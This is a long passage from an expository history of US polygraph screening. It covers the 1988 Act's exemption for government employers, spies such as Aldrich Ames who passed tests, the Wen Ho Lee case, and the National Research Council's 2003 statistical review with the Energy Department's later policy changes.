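The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments. A police department may therefore refuse to hire an applicant because she failed a polygraph test, although a shop may not ask her to take one.

The Senate committee gave mainly legal reasons for this exemption. It wrote that the Constitution gives public employees protections against their employers that private employees lack, and that courts were increasingly ruling against government polygraph tests. In October 1987, for example, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously ruled that a state agency's tests violated its employees' right to privacy. The committee added that it had found overwhelming evidence of abuse in private business. The small number of federal tests may also have mattered. Federal agencies other than the CIA gave about 22,600 tests in 1982, little more than 1 percent of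 the committee's figure for the whole country.

These reasons had some merit, but the constitutional protection was less certain than the committee suggested. In *Safeguarding National Security Information and Polygraph Examinations of Federal Employees*, Willard (1983) told Congress that most courts that had considered the question had allowed a government agency to dismiss an employee for refusing a polygraph test. Willard, a Justice Department official, had chaired the group whose recommendations led to NSDD-84.

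He also made the fullest case that government tests were more accurate than others. He said that most studies put the polygraph's accuracy between 70 and 95 percent, and that federal tests were probably near the top of that range. He argued that federal examiners had better training and instruments than many researchers, and that a senior examiner checked every chart. He added that real suspects had more to lose than laboratory volunteers, and that studies of real cases reported higher accuracy.

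Willard spoke before the Office of Technology Assessment had published its final figures, which do not support the last of these points very well. Much of the apparent advantage of the studies of real investigations came from their having fewer inconclusive results. In those studies, 19.1 percent of innocent people failed, compared with 14.1 percent in the experiments. Better training or a second opinion also could not show that a screening question works. Willard said only that it "would appear" that screening would give similar results if the questions were clear enough.

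The agencies also made claims that outsiders could not check. The CIA told the Office of Technology Assessment that it had classified research supporting its tests, but the office did not review that research. The NSA said that its false positive rate was very low. It also said that it did not classify people as truthful or deceptive, and that the most important results were what people disclosed before and after the polygraph recording. This was an argument that the tests were useful for getting disclosures. Secret research might have shown that the tests were also valid, but it gave legislators no good reason to believe so.

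In his stronger argument, Willard accepted that the polygraph might unfairly exclude some qualified applicants, but thought it more important to avoid hiring anyone who threatened national security. He could even quote the psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of the polygraph, who had written that the test seemed better at detecting liars than at recognising honest people, and that this bias might matter less in very high-security jobs.

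This would justify the unfairness if the test caught spies. An agency may reasonably turn away 50 honest applicants to stop one spy, but if the spy passes, it has lost 50 good employees and hired him anyway. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the people the government most wanted to catch might also be the best trained to avoid detection.

Willard replied that agencies used the test in addition to other checks, so a spy who passed was no more dangerous than before. That is true only if agencies don't relax the other checks when someone passes, and in 1951 the NSA's predecessor had relaxed them for that reason.

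The committee was reassured by the Defense Department's rules, under which nobody could lose a job for failing or refusing a test. It also believed that agencies never relied on a failed test without other evidence. But the CIA and NSA, which did most of the screening, had different rules. The NSA could refuse to hire anyone who did not complete the test. Willard said that the two agencies very rarely dismissed an employee solely because an examiner thought he was lying, but he defended their right to do so.

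The agencies' influence is hard to measure. The White House had supported them in 1983, and both the Senate bill and the final Act exempted the CIA and NSA by name. Thurmond noted that the security agencies apparently felt they needed the polygraph, "and they have access to it." He asked how senators would explain the double standard to voters. National security might explain part of the double standard, but not why Congress also exempted every town and school district in the country.

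### Written honesty tests

The Act would end most polygraph testing by private employers if they obeyed it. About 85 percent of their tests had been of job applicants and randomly chosen staff, though security and drug companies could continue some of these tests. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Labor Department to spend $1 million telling employers about the new rules, but had no basis for estimating how many complaints the department would have to investigate.

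After the ban, employers still wanted to know which applicants might steal, and the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources expected companies to look for other methods, some of them cheaper than the polygraph. One alternative, the written honesty test, was already on sale. Applicants answer questions about topics such as their attitude to theft and their own past conduct, and the publisher's scoring system turns the answers into a judgement of how honest they are likely to be. The test falls outside what Congress meant by a lie detector because it uses no mechanical or electrical device to read applicants' reactions.

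The committee had heard concerns about written psychological tests but did not restrict them, because it had received few complaints and seen little evidence of abuse. Quayle thought this "odd in the extreme" and said the bill's sponsors could have found complaints if they had looked.

He was right that a lack of complaints says little about validity. A person who has taken a polygraph test knows that someone has accused her of lying, while an applicant who fills in a form and never hears back may not know that she failed anything. Written tests spare people the sensors and the interrogation, which was a good reason to treat the tests less harshly. But the committee had banned polygraph screening chiefly because nobody could show that it worked, and it did not ask the publishers of written tests to meet the same standard.

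## Aldrich Ames and other spies who passed polygraph tests

When Congress exempted the CIA from the 1988 ban on polygraph tests, CIA officer Aldrich Ames had been spying for the Soviet Union for three years and had passed a polygraph test during that time. He passed again in 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. His case is unusually well documented because two official inquiries described how examiners tested him and how investigators interpreted the results.

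### What Ames sold

Ames began full-time work at the CIA in 1962. In 1983, despite heavy drinking and poor work in Mexico City, he became head of a branch that checked the agency's Soviet operations for signs of betrayal. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he was worried about debts and the cost of a divorce. In April 1985 he left an envelope at the Soviet embassy in Washington. It contained details of two or three cases and a request for $50,000. The KGB paid him in May. On June 13 he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources.

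The Soviet authorities then arrested one source after another. More than 20 operations were lost in 1985 and 1986. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer who had also gone to the KGB, could have been responsible for fewer than half of these losses. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence counted ten executed agents. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General called the losses "catastrophic and unprecedented". Ames received roughly $2.5 million.

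His most damaging disclosure came almost eleven months before his first test as a spy, so even a perfect lie detector could not have prevented it. But a perfect lie detector could have shortened the nearly eight years of spying that followed the test. In that time he gave the KGB the names of more officials who were helping the CIA, and information on American double agents.

### The test of 1986

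The CIA was supposed to retest its staff every five years, but it had fallen behind, and Ames had not taken a polygraph test since 1976. He had to take one on May 2, 1986, before a posting to Rome. He later recalled being "very anxious and tremendously worried".

The examiner asked about money, contacts with foreign intelligence services and leaks of classified information. Ames reacted when asked whether a foreign service had ever "pitched" him, or asked him to work for it. He explained that he had helped to pitch potential sources, that a recent defector might have told the Soviets about him, and that he was afraid of being pitched in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions, described Ames as "bright [and] direct" and judged him truthful, and the examiner's supervisors agreed.

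An honest officer who worked on Soviet cases might have given the same explanation, and the examiner had nothing to check it against. The question was also poorly suited to catching Ames. He had approached the KGB himself, so he could deny being pitched without strictly lying.

In June 1993 the FBI reexamined the charts and concluded that the examiner had never resolved Ames's reaction to the pitch question. It also saw significant signs of deception on the questions about leaking classified material. If the FBI was right, the examiner missed useful evidence in the charts. But the FBI was by then investigating Ames as a probable spy, and people who expect to find deception in a chart are more likely to see it. A fairer check would have mixed his charts with other officers' charts and given them to examiners who did not know which were his.

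CIA examiners offered a different explanation. The agency's Inspector General had found that the 1986 examiner was "too chummy" with Ames. Several current and former examiners told his investigators that this friendliness left Ames with no fear of detection, so he did not react as a liar should. On this view, the charts were invalid and nobody could have read them correctly.

Both explanations protect the polygraph's reputation, but they are hard to reconcile. The FBI's account requires the 1986 charts to show clear signs of deception, while the examiners' account explains why the charts had no reliable signs. Ames remembered being frightened, which also counts against the examiners' account, although he may have calmed down once the session began. In any case, learning in 1994 that the charts were invalid could not have helped the CIA, because its examiner and his supervisors had accepted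 them in 1986.

Nobody suspected Ames at the time, and the test result gave no one a reason to. Ames said that passing made him more confident and less anxious.

### The test of 1991

In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames was living beyond his means. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but had bought a $540,000 house, apparently without a mortgage. He said the money came from his wife's family, but the colleague knew they were not wealthy. An investigator soon found records of three large cash transactions, but then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the inquiry.

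In the autumn of 1990 investigators decided that Ames should have a new background check and polygraph test. They waited until his next routine test was due, in 1991, so that he would not realise they suspected him. The memo asking for the check, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence printed, listed his unexplained spending and his pass on the 1986 polygraph test.

In a thorough background check, former colleagues described Ames's spending, his carelessness with classified papers and his frequent contacts with Soviet officials in Rome. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then withdrew the remark. But the investigators sent in their results on April 12, 1991, the day of the polygraph test, and the examiner did not see them.

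The examiner knew there was some question about Ames's money, but not the details. Before the test, Ames volunteered that most of it came from his mother-in-law. The examiner then asked whether he was hiding any financial difficulties from the agency. Ames said no and showed no sign of deception. This answer may well have been true, since he had more money than he could explain.

He also showed no reaction when asked whether he was working for a foreign intelligence service. He did react to a question about concealing contacts with foreign nationals, and kept reacting for several hours. The examiner recorded the test as incomplete. Four days later, a different examiner tested Ames, who showed no reaction to the question and passed. The first examiner wrote in a note on the file that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation."

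A second test is fair to an innocent person who reacted out of fear, but it also gives a spy another chance to pass. Suppose a spy has a 30 percent chance of passing any one test, and the result of one test does not affect the next. If the agency accepts a pass on either of two attempts, his chance of passing rises to 51 percent.

Ames told his interrogators that he had used no particular technique to pass the polygraph, such as the deliberate physical or mental tricks that some people try. He knew how examiners worked, and the KGB had advised him to "just relax, don't worry, you have nothing to fear."

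### What investigators did with the pass

The polygraph result made the investigators less suspicious. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they thought the test and the background check together gave Ames "a clean bill of health". In July a CIA officer in Colombia reported, on very limited information, that Ames's wife's family was prominent and financially stable. In the autumn of 1991 the CIA put the inquiry into Ames on hold because of this report, the background check and the polygraph result.

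Passing the 1991 polygraph test was one of the things that lowered suspicion of Ames. In 1983 Willard had assured Congress that a spy who passed a test was no more dangerous than before, because the agencies also used other checks. But investigators suspended one of those checks on Ames partly because he had passed.

Ames remained under some suspicion after he passed. In August 1991 a new team from the CIA and FBI listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost operations and chose 29 for closer attention. Ames was at the top of the shorter list. The team later decided to test people on the longer list, but only those who had not taken a polygraph test since 1985. Ames had taken two since then, so the rule excluded him.

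The team returned to Ames's finances in the spring of 1992. That August it found that many of his bank deposits in 1985 and 1986 matched his meetings with a Soviet embassy official. Investigators could have obtained this information years earlier, but nobody had asked for it. The CIA Inspector General estimated that neglecting the financial inquiry had delayed identifying Ames by at least two years. The pause after the polygraph test accounts for only about six months of that delay.

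### Errors of the test and errors of the people using it

The CIA Inspector General found it hard to conclude that the polygraph itself was inadequate, because the main failing was that CIA offices had not shared what they knew about Ames. Both examiners who tested him in 1991 said that knowing the details of his finances could have significantly changed their approach. The Inspector General also found that the security office was behind on the tests due every five years, and that its managers had stressed successful completion. Many examiners took this to mean that quantity mattered more than quality. The office had also lost experienced examiners, and many staff blamed its policy of promoting generalists.

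These were serious mistakes that an agency could correct, but they do not fully explain why Ames passed. In 1991 the examiner asked him directly whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, which was the question the test was meant to answer. Ames lied, and the examiner saw no reaction, so the test produced a false negative.

An examiner who knew about the cash deposits might have frightened Ames into reacting, or even into confessing. But if an examiner can recognise a spy only after seeing the spy's bank records, those records provide most of the evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence made a similar point more cautiously. It wrote that if Ames was telling the truth about how he passed, the problem went beyond badly prepared examiners, and the CIA should rely much less on polygraph results.

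The investigators also inferred too much from the result. Nobody had asked Ames about his house or his cash deposits during the test, so passing even a perfectly accurate polygraph would not have been evidence that he had come by the money honestly.

In 1988 the CIA received a tip that another officer, who had difficulty getting through routine polygraph tests, was spending more than a CIA salary allowed. The only investigator assigned to the lost Soviet cases spent a year investigating the tip. The money turned out to be a spouse's inheritance, and the case had nothing to do with the lost agents, but the CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations. It may have done so because of damaging admissions the officer had made in earlier tests, though none were about security as such. By contrast, Ames kept most of his access to secrets even though he could not account for his money.

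### Chin, Koecher, the Cuban agents and Montes

Other spies passed American polygraph tests before and after Ames. The government has published less about most of their cases, and it is often unclear how much weight officials gave the results.

Larry Wu-Tai Chin translated Chinese broadcasts and documents for the CIA and spied for China for about three decades. He had already been spying for many years when the agency gave him a polygraph test in 1970, and he passed. He kept his access until he retired in 1981, and the FBI arrested him in 1985 after a Chinese intelligence officer defected. Nothing suggests that the CIA already doubted him, so the test seems to have failed to raise suspicion rather than to have removed it.

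Czechoslovakia's communist intelligence service sent Karl Koecher to the United States in 1965, posing as a refugee. He passed a polygraph test and began translating for the CIA in 1973. In his case, too, the test merely failed to raise suspicion. But wrongly passing an applicant can do as much harm as wrongly clearing a suspect, because the applicant can then gain access to secrets that he would not otherwise have had, as Koecher did. The FBI arrested him in 1984, and the United States sent him east in a prisoner exchange in 1986.

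In 1987 the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and revealed that Cuba controlled most, perhaps all, of the people the CIA believed it had recruited there. Published accounts usually describe several dozen double agents, many of whom had passed polygraph tests. The CIA tests foreign agents to decide whether to trust them, so these passes probably lowered suspicion. But without the agents' files, outsiders cannot tell how often a pass resolved officers' doubts and how often the officers already trusted the agent. By Sullivan's account, tests had helped to expose Chinese-controlled agents in Korea in 1951. An officer who remembered that success would have had some reason to trust a pass in Cuba.

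Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba, began working for Cuban intelligence before she joined the agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph test in 1994. Two years later, a colleague reported his doubts about her to a security officer, who interviewed her and did not pursue the matter. Having passed the test may have helped her then, but the public accounts do not establish that it did. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

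### Admissions, deterrence and Harold Nicholson

Defenders of testing can reply that the polygraph has also had successes. The main collection of these is a report by SECOM, the intelligence agencies' joint security committee. It gathered cases from every agency that used the polygraph, mostly from January 1980 to September 1983, in which the test revealed information the agency did not have. The report states that it covers only the test's utility, not its validity.

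Howard's case shows that such an admission can help an agency identify an unsuitable officer without helping it dismiss him safely. In 1983, he made admissions during a polygraph test that showed he was unsuitable for the CIA, which abruptly dismissed him. But he had been training for a posting to Moscow and already knew about operations there. He grew bitter and, late in 1984, decided to take revenge by betraying those operations.

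Polygraph results can also help investigators drop a mistaken theory. In late 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow, confessed to a relationship with the KGB. For months investigators wondered whether he had let Soviet officers into the building, where they might have learned the names of the lost agents. Lonetree denied it, and polygraph tests supported his denial. By August 1987 most of the CIA's investigators had given up the theory, and as far as anyone now knows, they were right.

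The best evidence of deterrence comes from Ames himself. He said he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a test the following year. He told the CIA Inspector General that not expecting a test soon was one of several things that made the decision easier. This is a convicted spy's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the polygraph's deterrent effect. His account supports testing employees frequently, or at least making them believe a test could come at any time.

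But Ames kept spying after 1986, even though he knew that the CIA was testing its staff every five years. A test that deters people from starting to spy may do little to stop those who already have, especially once they have passed it. Every publicised case like his also gives potential spies a reason to doubt that the polygraph works.

Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who spied for Russia from 1994, is a stronger example for the polygraph's defenders. In routine tests in late 1995, his charts indicated deception on questions about unauthorised contact with a foreign intelligence service. He did not confess, but the results helped draw attention to him. Investigators examined his finances and travel and found large deposits after trips abroad. The FBI arrested him in November 1996, and he later pleaded guilty.

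In the Nicholson case, the chart itself seems to have been of some use, which can't be shown for most polygraph confessions. The CIA also used the result sensibly, as a reason to look for better evidence. But we can't tell from his case how many innocent officers reacted the same way, or how many spies did not.

### Why lists of cases give no error rate

Ames, Chin, Koecher and Montes all passed polygraph tests. Their cases don't establish that the polygraph is nearly useless against spies, nor does the SECOM survey establish that it is very effective. An accuracy rate can't be calculated from either list, because both leave out people whose results nobody ever checked.

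Suppose that two agencies, each with its own test, examine 20 spies. The first agency's test is good and the second's is bad:

| | Good test | Bad test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 15 | 5 |
| Spies who pass | 5 | 15 |
| Failed spies who confess to spying | 0 | 5 |
| Passed spies whom a defector later exposes | 3 | 0 |

The first agency turns away 15 spies as unsuitable applicants without learning that they were spies. It knows only about the three spies who passed, so its test appears to have failed every time. The second agency knows of five spies who failed and confessed, and of none who passed, so its test appears perfect. Someone who relied on the known cases would therefore choose the second agency's test, even though it is the worse one.

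The table also leaves out the honest people who failed. Real spies are too rare to provide enough independently confirmed cases for a proper study of accuracy. But one spy who passed refutes any claim that the test never misses a spy, and Ames's two passes are good evidence that a pass should not end an inquiry.

### More testing after each failure

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that "the polygraph cannot be relied upon with certainty to detect deception" and recommended a fundamental reassessment of its place in CIA security. But the committee also recommended making the tests more useful, with random tests at little or no notice, varied techniques and better supervision of examiners. An agency could make those improvements without ever settling what place the polygraph should have.

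The committee was clearer about how to treat people who failed. It noted that a result indicating deception was often useless without an admission. If someone in a particularly sensitive post kept reacting and admitted nothing, the committee said, the CIA should investigate further and, if it could not resolve the matter, be free to move that person to less sensitive work without prejudice. Financial and travel records had helped expose Ames, and Congress had meanwhile given investigators more power to see such records for employees with access to secrets.

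The FBI had resisted the polygraph under Hoover but began testing new recruits in 1994. It did not test most existing employees. One of them, an agent named Robert Hanssen, had first sold secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979 and never took an FBI polygraph test before the bureau arrested him in February 2001. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the Attorney General then asked the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General to review how the FBI had performed. Within weeks, without waiting for the findings, the bureau ordered tests for about 500 employees with access to its most sensitive information, and it later expanded the testing. The Energy Department had already begun testing nuclear weapons scientists in 1999, during the investigation of Wen Ho Lee.

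The Hanssen case shows that the FBI's other safeguards were weak, but not that a polygraph test would have caught him. He might have failed a test, given up spying for fear of one, or passed as Ames did and gained some of the same protection.

Several things probably made more testing attractive anyway. The CIA Inspector General had blamed Ames's passes mainly on poor coordination and weaknesses in how the CIA ran its tests, so improving the tests seemed the natural remedy. Ames's remark about deterrence gave officials a respectable reason to test more often. An agency can also start testing within weeks, but may need years to improve its supervision or persuade rival offices to share information.

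Officials also had their own reputations to consider. When a spy is discovered, an agency head who had him tested can say that he used every available safeguard, while one who never ordered a test, as with Hanssen, has to explain why not. Few people will ask about the honest employees whose careers stalled after a bad polygraph result.

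## The nuclear weapons laboratories and the scientific review of 2003

In 1984 the FBI gave a polygraph test to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, after reports that he had made unauthorised contact with representatives of China. The FBI then closed the case, partly because he had passed. Fourteen years later he took another test, and examiners disagreed on what his charts meant. According to the National Research Council, his case led Congress to require polygraph tests at the laboratories and indirectly prompted the council's review of the evidence.

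### Wen Ho Lee's charts

By 1998 American officials believed that China had stolen secrets about the W88 nuclear warhead, and the FBI suspected Lee. On December 23 an examiner from Wackenhut, a security company working for the Department of Energy, gave him a polygraph test. In the interview beforehand, Lee disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had visited his Beijing hotel room in 1988 and that one had asked about the W88's detonation system. Lee said he had replied that he didn't know.

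The examiner then asked four questions, including "Have you ever committed espionage against the United States?", and judged Lee truthful. *The FBI's Investigation of Wen Ho Lee and Sylvia Lee*, a chapter of a Justice Department review, records that FBI agents heard that Lee not only passed but "blew it away". CBS News' *Lee Polygraph Scores* later reproduced score sheets from the examiner, a supervisor and a quality control reviewer. All three had marked the charts as showing no significant response.

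In January 1999, however, the manager of the department's polygraph programme looked at the charts and could not reproduce the result or say whether Lee had told the truth. On February 2 the FBI's polygraph unit decided that he had not passed and that his answers seemed "inconclusive if not deceptive". By then the first verdict had influenced the investigation. The FBI's Albuquerque office, which took a month to obtain the charts, had reported on January 22 that it had no grounds to think Lee was being deceptive, and it gave his pass as one of the reasons.

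The FBI tested Lee again on February 10. This time the examiner judged him deceptive on two questions and found his results on two others inconclusive. In March Lee agreed to a search of his office, which led investigators to discover that he had mishandled sensitive computer files. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences but, as the Congressional Research Service's *China* notes, never with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national security information.

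We can say with confidence only that trained examiners read the same charts differently, and that investigators relied on the first reading before anyone had checked it properly. Lee's wrongdoing does not show that the later reviewers were right, because the December questions were not about copying computer files, and nobody has established that he gave China the W88 secrets. The reviewers also knew that the charts belonged to a suspected spy, as the FBI did when it reread Ames's.

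### Congress orders more tests than the department wants

The Department of Energy had inherited the weapons laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had stopped polygraph screening of workers at Oak Ridge in 1953. In February 1998 President Clinton told the department to protect its secrets better and to consider polygraph tests. The department began screening in March 1999 with about 800 employees. The questions covered subjects such as espionage, sabotage and unauthorised foreign contacts, but not drugs or other private conduct.

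*Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003), a report for Congress, describes how the programme grew. In August 1999 the department proposed testing about 3,000 people, but laboratory employees protested. In October Congress made the tests compulsory and extended them to 13,000 people. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said in December that testing about 800 would be enough and that he would ask Congress to change the law. Instead, Congress passed another law in October 2000 that raised the number to about 20,000. Some people had been counted in more than one category, and after correcting for this the department was left with about 16,000.

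A month after that second law, the department commissioned the National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body, to review the evidence. *National Academy of Sciences Polygraph Review*, a page on a website critical of the polygraph, puts the cost at $860,000 and gives much of the credit for the review to Senator Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico, where Los Alamos is. Congress had ordered the tests before it had the review, although the 1983 review had already found little support for screening. In December 2001 Congress told the department to write a new rule that took the coming findings into account.

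### How the committee judged the evidence

The National Research Council released its review in October 2002 and published it as a book in 2003. The committee included statisticians, psychologists and a law professor. None of them had done polygraph research, so they had no technique of their own to defend, unlike the examiners who carried out the American Polygraph Association's 2011 survey.

The committee set minimum standards, which were not especially demanding, and used the 57 studies that met them. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 3,099 tests of people such as students and military trainees. The other seven used 582 tests from the files of police or private examiners, in cases where a confession or other strong evidence later indicated who had lied. Most of the relevant research fell below the quality that America's main scientific funding bodies normally require.

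To compare the studies, the committee calculated an accuracy index for each one that does not depend on where the examiner sets the cut-off. The index is the area under the curve that plots the share of liars caught against the share of honest people failed at every possible cut-off. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. It is 0.5 for a test no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test.

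The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in real investigations. But among studies in which about 10 percent of honest people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The committee concluded that specific-incident tests distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when examinees have not learned how to beat them.

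The review committee also thought these figures were probably too high for everyday use. Medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary clinics than in the first studies, where researchers choose clear-cut cases and expert staff run the tests. The polygraph studies had similar advantages, and the studies of real investigations also left out the many cases in which nobody learned the truth.

The committee found only one study of real screening, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and it didn't meet the minimum standards. The study's accuracy index was 0.81, but the examiners had asked about matters such as criminal convictions, bankruptcy and marijuana, so a good result would not show that the polygraph can find a spy.

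The Energy Department used a screening technique called the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, which the Defense Department's polygraph institute had tried out on volunteers, some of whom had committed staged offences. In one experiment, examiners caught about 85 percent of the liars and cleared about 78 percent of the honest people, an accuracy index of 0.90. But the liars had been told to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so when someone failed the test and did not confess, the examiner could tell he had made a mistake. He could then question that participant further, and if he found another explanation for her reactions, the researchers might drop her from the study.

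Excluding people who fail makes a test look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 honest volunteers fail, and the examiners find excuses to drop ten of them from the results. The researchers then report ten failures among 90 people, or 11 percent, when the true figure is 20 percent.

In some of the screening experiments, examiners also could not reliably tell which question a person had lied about, even when they correctly judged that she was lying. A spy might therefore react to the test, be questioned about the wrong subject, admit a minor lapse and leave the examiner satisfied.

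### A field without usable records

The National Research Council also criticized polygraph research as a field. Researchers had worked in relative isolation from related sciences and had not built up knowledge the way other fields do. The committee checked whether newer studies reported better accuracy than older ones and found, if anything, a slight trend toward lower accuracy.

Security agencies could have supplied some of the missing evidence, since they tested thousands of people a year. But the committee found that they did not record results in a form that anyone could use to measure accuracy. They also had no settled definition of success. Sometimes they judged the test by whether it found serious security violations, and sometimes by whether it produced any admission, so a test could count as a success even if it missed a spy who admitted only to leaving a safe unlocked.

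Agencies seldom learn whether a particular employee was lying, but they could have tested the polygraph by sending examiners a mix of ordinary employees and volunteers with a secret to hide, then counting how many of the volunteers failed. The committee asked the agencies for classified research on countermeasures, the tricks people use to beat the test, but received none.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

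To explain the problem with screening, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve, and calculated the results at two cut-offs.

With a strict cut-off, eight of the ten spies (80 percent) fail, but so do 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees (about 16 percent). With a lenient cut-off, only 39 loyal employees (about 0.4 percent) fail, but only two of the spies do.

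| | Strict: spies | Strict: loyal employees | Lenient: spies | Lenient: loyal employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

Under the strict cut-off, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. About 200 loyal employees come under suspicion for every spy the test catches. The lenient cut-off reduces this to about 20, but eight spies pass the test and stay at work.

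An index of 0.90 also does not mean that 90 percent of verdicts are right. In the example, the strict cut-off gives 8,400 correct verdicts out of 10,000, or 84 percent. The lenient one misses most of the spies but gives 9,953 correct verdicts, or 99.5 percent, which is still below the 99.9 percent an agency would get by declaring everyone loyal without testing anyone.

Passing the test is also weaker evidence that someone is not a spy than it seems. Before the test, one employee in 1,000 is a spy. Among those who pass under the lenient cut-off, about one in 1,250 still is. The strict cut-off is a real improvement, lowering the share to about one in 4,200.

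The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI all reported that very few people failed their screening tests. The committee concluded that any programme with so few failures must be missing most of the deceptive people. Doctors also screen patients with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, which the security agencies did not have. The committee told the Energy Department that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees.

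### The department keeps its policy, then narrows it

On April 14, 2003, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed keeping the existing programme. He cited the war in Iraq and the fight against terrorism, and said that the department used a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The department also argued that, because it held nuclear weapons secrets, it had to avoid anything people might misinterpret as a relaxation of controls. This argument is about appearing strict, so it would apply equally to a test that didn't work.

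Most of the public comments were critical. Bingaman warned that relying on an inaccurate test could create false confidence. Pete Domenici, the other senator from New Mexico, called the system "too much an affront" after such thorough criticism. The department then reconsidered, and in September its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, told Congress he had recommended limiting compulsory screening to people with regular access to the most sensitive information. This would reduce the number covered from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

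The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) set out this proposal and made the fullest case for continuing to test. The department acknowledged that it did not know how many honest people failed for each guilty one, but said that other agencies had used screening to uncover applicants sent by foreign governments and that some employees had admitted passing secrets to foreign intelligence services. It gave no numbers for these successes.

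The department also compared a failed test to an anonymous tip. Tips are often mistaken or malicious, but investigators still follow them up, and nobody loses a job over a tip alone. The comparison is a sensible answer to the charge that the polygraph is imperfect, since background checks are imperfect too. But a tip usually contains something to check, such as a name or a meeting. An investigator may learn from a failed screening test only that someone reacted to a general question, and perhaps not the one she lied about. If he finds nothing, he still can't prove that she has never talked to a foreign agent. The committee had also found essentially no evidence that polygraph tests add anything to what other methods reveal.

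The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further than the 2005 proposal. It ended routine polygraph screening of applicants and employees and required a test only in certain situations:

- a review of someone's file raised unresolved questions about foreign connections;
- another agency required a test before an employee could join its work or transfer to it;
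- the department selected an employee at random;
- the department was investigating a specific incident.

The department would not take away anyone's job or access to secrets solely because of a test result. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, an updated edition of Cumming's report.

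Someone who fails the test is more likely to be a spy if the people tested were already under some doubt. Simply testing fewer people reduces the number of loyal employees who fail, but doesn't change those odds. Suppose investigators have doubts about 1,000 employees, of whom 50 are hiding something. With the committee's strict cut-off, 40 of the 50 would fail, along with about 152 of the other 950, or roughly four false alarms for each correct one instead of 200. The department's random tests lack this advantage because nobody has a particular reason to suspect the people selected.

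Most of those who commented on the 2005 proposal wanted the department to stop polygraph screening altogether. The department replied that it could not lawfully abandon the test, because Congress had ordered a new polygraph programme while knowing about the scientific controversy. Congress had also told the department to consider the science, but the department took the order to mean that Congress had already decided to keep using the test. In August 2026 the rule was still in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, and still included polygraph tests.

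### Deterrence and belief

The department justified its random tests mainly as a deterrent. It quoted the committee's statements that random testing probably deters people better than testing at fixed intervals, and that screening might discourage leaks and encourage admissions. An employee who might face a test at any time has some reason not to start selling secrets, as Ames suggested.

But deterrence depends on what people believe about the test, and the National Research Council expected that evidence against the polygraph's validity would eventually weaken the effect. This is especially likely among nuclear scientists, many of whom could read the review and check its arithmetic. A panel that visited the laboratories for the House intelligence committee in 2000 found that many staff already had a very negative attitude to the polygraph. The panel still considered the test essential to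 counterintelligence, but thought it would not work until the people subject to it accepted it.

A spy who thinks polygraph charts are meaningless may still fear the test, because he could fail by bad luck and investigators might then look at his bank accounts. This is a better argument for deterrence than the one the department gave. But in that case the investigation deters him, and the department could achieve the same effect by examining the finances and travel of randomly chosen employees. That would cost more per person than a polygraph test, but it would produce evidence that investigators could check.

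The committee worried more about security officials who believed too strongly in the polygraph than about other employees who did, because the officials might relax other precautions when someone passed. An agency that relies on deterrence therefore wants its security officers to trust the test less than the rest of its staff do, although the test is meant to deter those officers too.

### Research since 2003

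The committee recommended a broad research programme on ways to detect and deter security threats, much of it to be run by an organisation that did not use lie detectors or train examiners. Congress provided $500,000 for a study of new methods. The resulting report, which Congress received in 2006, called for standard ways to compare techniques and for more data on actual security breaches. Congress had asked which agencies should support further research, but the Congressional Research Service found that the report did not identify them.

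The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar concluded in *Current Status of Forensic Lie Detection With the Comparison Question Technique* (2019) that the quality of the research had changed little since the 2003 review and that the review's main conclusions still stood. Iacono had spoken to the review committee, and Ben-Shakhar had been one of the outside experts who commented on its draft.

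The polygraph's defenders can cite the 2021 analysis by Honts and his colleagues (Honts had also spoken to the committee). It supports the view that the comparison question test does better than chance, which the committee had already accepted. It also found that results were better when examinees were more motivated. The committee had left open whether motivation has this effect. In 2003 it knew of earlier analyses with similar findings, but considered them too limited to settle the question.

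The committee had also raised the opposite possibility, that higher stakes make innocent people more afraid and so more likely to fail. An average over many experiments cannot rule this out for someone whose career depends on the result, because few researchers can put a volunteer's career at risk. It also cannot show how well the test works when the examiner has no particular incident to ask about, as in the department's random tests.

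## Border agency applicants and the leak investigations of 2025 and 2026

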